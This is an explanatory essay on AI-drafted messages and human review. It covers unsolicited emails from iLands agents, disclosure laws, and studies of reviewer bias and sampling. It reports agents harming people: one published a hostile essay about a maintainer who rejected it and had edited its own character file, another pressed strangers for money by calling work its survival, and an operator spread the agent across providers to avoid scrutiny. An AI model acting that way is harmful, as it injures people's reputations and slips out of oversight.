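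The largest wave of unsolicited email came from iLands, a platform that opened to the public in July 2026. Its users create AI agents that can have their own email addresses and sell services. The agents need tokens to pay for the computing they run on, and can earn them by finding work. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists some of the offers his newsroom received, including fact-checking an article for $20 and explaining, for a fee, what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, a New York University academic who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails from agents in a week, most of them asking for money in some form. Sebo later put the number above 50.

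Some of these messages put emotional pressure on the reader. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child of about ten or twelve. Yun wrote that it had received no orders in 26 days and that looking for work was "a survival mechanic for me". A freelance writer received more than a dozen pitches from agents in three days, according to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). The agents offered, for around $25, to do the research that he does for a living.

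Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo. He said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but accepted that the burden on recipients was "just as real". The company added an unsubscribe link and said it was considering limits on how often agents could write.

### Harm that nobody chose

Tang's statement raises a problem that philosophers call the *responsibility gap*. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and so behave in ways that the people who build and run them cannot predict.

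People are usually blamed for harms they intended or should have foreseen. MJ Rathbun's operator claims not to have intended the attack on Shambaugh, and few people in February 2026 would have predicted that a coding agent would respond to a rejection by publishing an essay about the person who rejected it. The agent could also rewrite the file that described its character, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Blaming the agent doesn't help either, because although it published an apology, it can't compensate Shambaugh or suffer any penalty. On this argument, nobody is responsible for the real injury he suffered.

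The usual reply is that whoever deployed the agent chose the risk. AI Weirdness, a blog about the oddities of machine learning, argues that anyone who lets an agent interact with people unsupervised risks annoying or harming them. The operator only needed to know that an agent with a public blog, instructions to write often about its work and nobody checking its posts might one day publish something false about a person it had dealt with, even if this particular post was hard to foresee. The operator also chose to let the agent edit its own character, and left it running for six days after the post appeared, when the harm was no longer unforeseen.

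The reply is just as strong against iLands. The company gave agents a budget that shrinks as they work, a way to refill it by earning, and the ability to email anyone. That design made it likely that some agents would ask strangers for money, even without instructions to do so.

A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) argues that AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can, so the human bears the blame. The conclusion is sensible, but the comparison leaves out a difficulty, because a typist chooses every word and the AI's operator apparently chose none. The operator is more like a dog owner, who doesn't choose whom her dog bites but is responsible if she lets it run loose near a playground.

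The reply does not settle how much blame the operator deserves. The software behind MJ Rathbun had been available for only about two weeks, and an early user who underestimated a new risk is less to blame than someone who repeats the mistake now. But the operator can be held accountable before that question is settled, just as Rivers held Air Canada liable without asking whether anybody there had meant to mislead Moffatt.

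Two practical gaps remain even if the philosophical one closes. First, several parties may share control, such as the user who set up an iLands agent, the company that runs the platform and the developer of the underlying model. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers so that no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. Second, the victim may be unable to find anyone to hold responsible. The person who ran the agent still hasn't been publicly identified, so Shambaugh has nobody to sue or even to argue with.

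A hospital or charity is easier to hold to account because its name is on the letter. If someone reviews each message before it goes out, that person can also be blamed, though perhaps unfairly (see *Checking a finished draft compared with writing with help*).

### The cost to the person who reads it

Most of the iLands emails damaged nobody's reputation, but their recipients complained about the time they took. JayJay, the founder of a small software company, received two such emails in one day. He writes in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* that an agent makes an email easy to send but saves him none of the time it takes to read.

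The imbalance is old, but the size of it is new. A sender who earns *v* from each sale and pays *c* for each email breaks even when the share of recipients who buy is

*c* ÷ *v*.

Suppose a person selling a $20 service spends five minutes researching and emailing each recipient, and her time is worth $20 an hour. Each email costs her about $1.67, so one recipient in 12 has to buy for her to break even. If an agent can produce a similar email for one cent, she breaks even with one buyer in 2,000. If each recipient spends 30 seconds reading, that adds up to nearly 17 hours for one $20 sale. The one cent is a guess, but even if the true cost is several times higher, recipients still spend hours reading for each sale.

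The emails' quality makes this worse. JayJay's two emails were relevant and specific, and he admits he couldn't fault one agent's choice of recipient. A message that mentioned his product and his competitors used to show that someone had spent a few minutes on him. Kgomo received a similar pitch, and he notes in *When the Senders Are Machines* that readers can dismiss an irrelevant email at once but have to think about a plausible criticism of their own work. He also distinguishes relevance from permission, since an email can be useful to someone who never agreed to receive it.

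Emails from AI agents could waste a lot of time in total, even if each one takes little time to read. Binksmith thought his agents had probably wasted very little time, and he was surely right about Pike's email alone, which takes a minute to read. Human salespeople also send unwanted email, and some cold approaches lead to work that both sides are glad of. But those defences consider one email at a time. By late September iLands displayed a figure of more than 81,000 active agents, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). If each agent wrote to one stranger a day, and each stranger took 30 seconds to read and delete the message, recipients would lose 675 hours a day. Nobody has published how many emails the agents send.

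Unsubscribe links reduce the burden on recipients, but people still have to opt out after the first message has interrupted them. Letting people opt in, as Givzey's pilot did with donors, avoids this. When a sender can't ask first, JayJay suggests that an agent write only to people its owner would have contacted personally, and stop after one message unless it gets a reply.

Willison goes further and argues that a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Having a person review each email would protect strangers even if she never noticed a mistake, because sending emails would again take some of her time. If she spent a minute approving each one, sending 2,000 would take more than 33 hours, and she would soon start choosing whom to write to.

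### What disclosure laws require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known general law on disclosing the use of AI. Three of its duties concern text.

| Duty | Who has it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | The provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it | It is obvious from the context |
| Mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it | The provider | The system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's text |
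| Label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | The organisation using the system | A person has reviewed the text, or it has been under editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments that took effect in July postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, but not the duties to tell people they are dealing with AI and to label published text. Only providers of generative systems already on the market got a few more months to add the machine-readable marks.

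An AI support agent that signs its emails "Sam" would now need to make clear to European customers that it is software, in its first reply at the latest. If an employee reads the agent's draft and sends it herself, the customer is probably dealing with the employee, and this duty would not apply. European law therefore seems to treat human review much as California law does for messages to patients.

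The exception for published text requires more than California's does. Someone must review the text, and a person or organisation must also take editorial responsibility for it. If the reviewer misses an error, readers still aren't told that AI wrote the article, but they at least know who is responsible for it. The exception does not cover a private letter to a donor or patient, since the letter isn't published to inform the public. The rule also wouldn't have helped Shambaugh much, because the agent already presented itself as an AI. In addition, the Act places no user duties on people who run a system for purely personal purposes, and a hobbyist's experiment might qualify.

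American rules vary by state. A Maine law from 2025 forbids businesses to use a chatbot or similar technology in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think she is dealing with a human, unless they clearly tell her otherwise. The law doesn't require intent to deceive, so a company couldn't excuse an unlabelled chatbot called "Sam" by saying it hadn't meant to mislead customers.

These laws require AI messages to be labelled, but they don't address whether the AI should have written at all. The emails to Sebo, JayJay and Pike all disclosed that they came from AI. JayJay was glad of the honesty, but he compares the email to a recorded sales call, which is still unwelcome when the voice says it's a recording. Kgomo wants agents to disclose more, including whose authority they act on and how to reach someone who can stop them, which would have helped Shambaugh most.

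Older marketing laws cover consent to receive email. The American CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a business send a first commercial email as long as the recipient can opt out of more, while European rules generally require consent before a business sends marketing email to an individual. The email to Pike wasn't selling anything, so probably neither would have applied.

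## Checking a finished draft compared with writing with help

Californian and European law relax some disclosure duties once a person has reviewed an AI-written text, and guidance for lawyers and fundraisers also relies on review. An organisation that wants human involvement could instead have a person write the message with the software's help. The argument for this in the widow's case was that a writer who knew her would have something to say and could explain it later, whereas a reviewer could approve a draft just by not objecting to it.

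Part of that argument is about staffing. The fundraiser who took the call could review the draft, and a colleague who had never heard of the widow could write the letter with AI help. Knowing the recipient is a reason to assign someone the letter under either arrangement.

The two arrangements differ in the order of work, since a reviewer sees the text before she has decided what to say. Rejecting a finished draft also takes more effort than rejecting a suggestion, because the reviewer has to start the letter from scratch, while an author writing with help can carry on with her own sentence.

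### Forty notes in twenty minutes

Nathan Chappell of Virtuous says a review is meaningful only if the reviewer understands the draft well enough to catch an error, knows the context that the model lacks, and is genuinely free to say no. He thinks most organisations meet none of these conditions. In his example, a gift officer with 20 minutes to review 40 AI-drafted notes has 30 seconds for each.

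At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 100-word note takes 25 seconds to read. That leaves her five seconds to remember who the donor is and decide whether the note suits him. She has time to notice "Dear Robert" in a letter to Robert's widow, but not to open the widow's record.

An experiment with simulated political mail gives a rough idea of how long careful work would take. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 120 people to act as staff in legislators' offices and answer three emails from constituents. A third wrote without AI help, a third could request suggestions of about a sentence from GPT-3 as they wrote, and a third could have GPT-3 generate a full draft and then edit it. The table scales the average times up to 40 notes.

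| Method | Time for 40 notes | Saved compared with writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approving drafts at 30 seconds each | 20 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Editing full drafts | 1 hour 54 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Writing with sentence suggestions | 3 hours 30 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Writing alone | 3 hours 39 minutes | |

On these figures, reading and editing the notes properly would take nearly two staff hours, and the charity would keep a little over half the saving that the 20-minute approval seemed to offer. But participants had no records to consult. If the officer also spends two minutes reading each donor's history, editing takes 3 hours 14 minutes. She still saves an hour and 45 minutes compared with writing the notes alone, because she should read the history then too, but the saving falls from 48% to 35% of the work.

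The table gives little support for writing with help. Sentence suggestions saved so little time that the difference could be due to chance. This may be because participants had to choose among five suggestions each time. A fundraiser who has a current model turn rough lines into paragraphs would probably be much faster, but Fu and colleagues didn't test that.

Their results on quality further weaken the case for having people do the drafting. Separate readers rated the replies from 0 to 1 for how helpful and reasonable they were. Edited full drafts averaged 0.69, replies written with sentence suggestions 0.60 and replies written alone 0.57. GPT-3's unedited drafts scored 0.62. Editing a finished draft was therefore both the fastest method and the one readers rated highest.

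But none of the writers knew the people they were answering, so the experiment removed the main advantage an author is supposed to have. The readers also couldn't tell whether a reply had left out something that mattered to the constituent. The experiment is weak evidence about the letter to the widow, but good evidence for editing drafts when a stranger asks a common question.

Fu and colleagues also found signs of light review. Participants accepted 26% of the full drafts without any edits and discarded only two drafts in 120 replies. They felt less like they had written their emails themselves than the people with sentence suggestions did. They were keen to use such a tool for their own mail but less comfortable with their legislators using it to answer them.

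More time would help the gift officer meet Chappell's condition about catching errors, but not the other two. For those, her manager has to give her the drafts for donors she knows and accept that only 25 of the 40 notes might go out this week.

### What the critics of oversight say

Legal scholars and researchers in human-computer interaction have criticised the idea that a human check makes an automated system safe. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made solely by an algorithm, others stressed that staff could override the algorithm, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely.

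Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several parts of the United States overrode an algorithm's advice, but frequently to detain defendants it had recommended releasing. In some studies, automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

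Green concludes that requiring a human check gives governments false confidence in systems they should have questioned, and moves the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the frontline staff who operate it. California's exemption for reviewed patient messages looks like an example of this false confidence, given how many faulty drafts physicians missed in a simulation. Green would require an agency to show evidence that people can oversee a particular system, and to win public approval, before using it.

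Most of Green's evidence concerns risk scores and facial matches. A letter is easier to judge because the reviewer can read all of it, but she cannot see what it leaves out. Before relying on its reviewers, a charity or hospital could measure how many faults they catch. This is the useful part of his proposal, and it needs no new law.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her evidence comes from historical cases, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argues that public accounts of such accidents focused on the operators' errors and gave too little weight to the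 systems they had to work with. Case studies like these show that operators can be blamed in this way, but not how often this happens.

Chappell's gift officer is in the same position. If one of her 40 notes praises the care on the ward where a donor's husband suffered, the log will show that she approved it at 2.14 p.m., but not who gave her 20 minutes to check them all.

Guy Hanson, an executive at the email company Validity, told Search Engine Journal that marketing teams take the credit when AI succeeds but tend to blame procurement, the IT department or the vendor when it fails. This is one executive's impression, and he was talking about advertising. Still, it suggests that an approval step can leave an organisation with either a scapegoat or nobody to hold responsible. A fairer rule would hold managers responsible for errors made likely by the number of drafts they assign and the time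 they allow for reading them.

### How reviewing wears reviewers down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further than Green. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that approving an AI's output gradually damages the skills a person needs to judge it. The idea comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". She observed that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

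Their review of the research gives several reasons, besides automation bias, why reviewers miss errors. People agree with an AI more readily if they see its answer before forming their own, an effect called *anchoring*. Some readers treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. People who approve one request after another eventually stop paying close attention.

A person's attitude to AI may also matter. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people who viewed AI favourably failed to notice harmful disclosures of private information in messages an agent had drafted. If a charity picks the staff who are most enthusiastic about AI to check an agent's letters, they could be less careful than their colleagues would be.

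Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could make drafts easier and easier to approve, whether or not they are right.

The claims in this position paper vary in how well they are supported. Decades of research support those about anchoring and automation bias. The claim that people lose skills through using AI agents rests on newer and thinner evidence, including developers' own accounts of losing concentration. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Nobody in the literature reviewed seems to have spent a year following people who approve letters and measuring whether they got worse at it.

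For correspondence, the danger seems greatest for new staff. A fundraiser with ten years' experience who starts approving drafts still knows what a good condolence letter sounds like, at least for a while, but someone who joins the charity next year and only ever approves drafts may never learn. The argument also counts against some kinds of AI-assisted writing, not just approving drafts. One of the studies Mitchell and colleagues cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

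### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on combining people with AI. This meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, AI performed alone and the two performed together.

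The researchers measure differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). On decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.27). On creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, it did slightly better (*g* = 0.19). That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

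The finding only modestly supports writing with help over checking a finished draft. Clicking "approve" or "reject" is something like a decision task and writing a letter is a creation task, but a reviewer who rewrites half the draft is also creating text. Vaccaro and colleagues sorted their experiments by what people had to produce, not by whether they formed a view before or after seeing the AI's work.

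The comparison is also demanding, because a person working with AI has to do better than either the person or the AI alone. That test matters to an organisation that is willing to let the AI send messages alone. A therapist or lawyer who is not allowed to do that should compare working with AI to working without it, and the combination usually does better than the person alone.

Another of their results is more useful for deciding who should handle a letter. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they scored 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues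 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The fundraiser who took the widow's call is better able than the software to decide what the letter should say, so the two should produce a good letter together. A temporary worker who knows only what is in the database may add little, and could replace a good sentence with a worse one. This supports assigning letters to people who know the recipients, whether they write the letters or review drafts.

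When a person and an AI draft a message together, they divide the job in advance. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

### How suggestions change what authors say

The case for writing with help depends on the author keeping her own view of what to say while the software helps her say it. Several experiments cast doubt on whether she does.

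In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions as they typed from a model instructed to favour one side. Participants were about twice as likely to argue for either side when the model favoured it.

On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model, yet their opinions shifted too. In a later survey, 45% of those who had written with the favourable model said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, including more than half of those who disagreed with the suggestions.

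A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found a similar shift. According to its abstract, 2,582 people took part in two experiments, and those who used a biased assistant moved towards its position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent this. It also reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did, perhaps because participants had written the biased views themselves.

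That last result weakens the case for drafting, since it implies that help during writing can influence a person more than a finished text can. But the people who read ready-made arguments, unlike a reviewer, didn't have to edit or sign them. Other evidence suggests that a full draft would influence its reader more than short suggestions would. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text and gender bias, cites research in which longer, paragraph-length suggestions had a stronger effect on writers' opinions.

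The assistants in these experiments favoured one side of public questions, and a charity would have no reason to want that from its software. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* notes that this kind of influence may not matter much in a banal email. It could matter in a lawyer's advice or a doctor's reply, where which way the writer leans is important.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how the influence works by analysing the logs of 1,291 writing sessions and interviewing 19 people immediately after a writing task, while replaying each person's session on screen. Suggestions typically appeared when writers paused for about two seconds, often before they had finished thinking. Writers then spent their effort judging the suggestion instead of looking for an idea of their own. They were more likely to write about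 topics they had seen suggested, even after the researchers accounted for directly copied text. The writers still felt fully in control, because they could always edit.

An author who starts on a blank page can drift into reviewing, so that by the third paragraph she is accepting or refusing what the software offers. The risk depends on the design of the tool. Software that makes suggestions only when she asks would interrupt her less than software that makes them whenever she pauses.

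### Deciding the main point first

To prevent anchoring, Mitchell and colleagues recommend having the person record what she wants to say before the software shows her anything. The evidence suggests that this helps less than one would hope.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When it disagreed with them, they usually kept their own answer, but switched 33% of the time. Answering first therefore did not reliably stop the algorithm from swaying them. However, judging faces in a laboratory is very different from writing to a client.

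*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a full paragraph. An AI model then wrote a version from one of these three, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Every writer had therefore already set out their view in detail before seeing the AI's text. They edited that text only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own.

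Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI thought the same writers seemed clearer and better informed with AI, which the writers welcomed. The writers also seemed more confident, more optimistic, less angry and more politically extreme, though most said they did not want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up study with 669 people, warnings about such effects did not reliably change how often writers edited the text or preferred it.

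A fundraiser writing to the widow has reason to worry about the extra optimism. If the fundraiser types "say sorry about that night", the software may turn a plain apology into something more cheerful than intended.

The material the AI worked from made a considerable difference. Röttger and colleagues averaged the change in readers' impressions across 20 measures, each scored from 0 to 100.

| What the AI received | Average change |
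|---|---|
| A rating of the writer's agreement | 10.5 |
| The writer's bullet points | 10.2 |
| The writer's full paragraph, to improve | 6.0 |
| The writer's full paragraph, to rewrite | 4.8 |

These averages include changes that writers liked, such as greater clarity, so a lower figure isn't always better. But the text the AI wrote from bullet points was hardly any closer to the writer's own than the text it wrote from a number alone. This counts against the fundraiser's method in the earlier example, where she typed a few rough lines and the software turned them into paragraphs. Her notes would still ensure that the letter mentioned the nurse. To keep her own tone as well, she would do better to write a rough draft of the whole letter and ask the software to tidy it, although this takes longer.

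Recording the main point is still useful in a way these studies didn't measure. If the software keeps "apologise for the wait, mention the nurse, don't ask for money" next to the finished letter, the fundraiser can check all three points in a few seconds. A reviewer could write the same kind of note before opening a draft, and would then know to check whether it mentions the nurse.

### Planted errors and limits on volume

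A *planted error* is a mistake that an organisation puts into a draft to see whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss these errors should take a break, change tasks or be retrained, but they report no trial of this for correspondence. Airport security has long used a similar method, projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-rays of real bags.

Planting errors in drafts is a good way to test whether review works. Suppose a clinic plants ten errors over a month. A reviewer who catches only a third of errors has about a 0.3% chance of catching eight or more of the ten, so a score that high would be convincing evidence that she catches more than a third. The software has to stop any planted error she approves from being sent, or the test could harm a patient.

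The clinic should also plant omissions, by removing something important from a good draft, because a reviewer who catches ten misspelled names might still overlook a missing question about pregnancy. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any monitoring of reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reading carefully. A clinic could reduce both problems by using the results to set workloads rather than to rank employees.

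Limits on volume are simpler. At the editing speed in Fu's experiment, a person can edit about 21 replies an hour, so software that released no more than 20 drafts an hour would rule out Chappell's 20-minute session. Some evidence suggests that taking more time helps. In Jakesch's study, people who wrote their posts in under 160 seconds moved 0.38 points towards the model's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, while those who took four to six minutes moved 0.20. However, the slower writers may have cared more about the subject, and the model still influenced them.

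A limit on how many drafts a reviewer checks delays the rest. The manager can see this delay and hire someone, write to fewer people or decide that some messages don't need review. Without a limit, the reviewer handles the extra drafts by reading faster, and nobody else finds out about the shortage.

### The case for sampling routine messages

Reading every message can waste the attention that difficult messages need. Suppose a clinic sends 500 appointment reminders a week. At ten seconds each, a staff member would need about 83 minutes to read them all, and she would probably stop noticing mistakes well before the end.

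The clinic could instead have its software compare the name and date in every reminder with the calendar, which needs no judgement and doesn't tire anyone. Each week, a supervisor could then spend 50 minutes properly reading 25 reminders chosen at random, at two minutes each. If some other fault affected one reminder in 20, she would have a 72% chance of seeing it in the first week (1 − 0.95²⁵) and a 92% chance by the end of the second. She would also have half an hour left for the patients with harder questions.

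Sampling sent messages also catches changes made after approval. Search Engine Journal describes a bookshop whose holiday advertisement appeared with garbled text and the wrong photograph because Meta's advertising software had altered it after the staff approved it. The staff found out only when the photographer began getting complaints. Hanson recommends locking approved material against automatic changes, or comparing what went out with the approved version within 24 hours.

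Sampling may miss serious faults because they can be hard to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about different kinds of failure. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The study collected opinions and didn't test what people notice, but its findings are a good reason to restrict sampling to messages in which little can go badly wrong, where the wording is fixed, software can check the facts and the recipient can easily get a mistake corrected. An appointment reminder meets those conditions, but a thank-you for a memorial gift doesn't, even if the supervisor has already read many good ones.

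Even a reminder can start a conversation that isn't routine. The client with the broken wrist, for example, answered a message about a meeting by asking whether to settle. The safest rule is to send every written reply to a person, because the software then doesn't have to recognise which replies are important. The sources here report no trial of such a rule. If a tenth of the clinic's 500 patients wrote back and each answer took five and a half minutes, as it did for people who wrote alone in Fu's experiment, staff would need about four and a half hours a week. A button marked "I'll be there" would remove many of those replies, and most of the rest would be about something other than confirming attendance.
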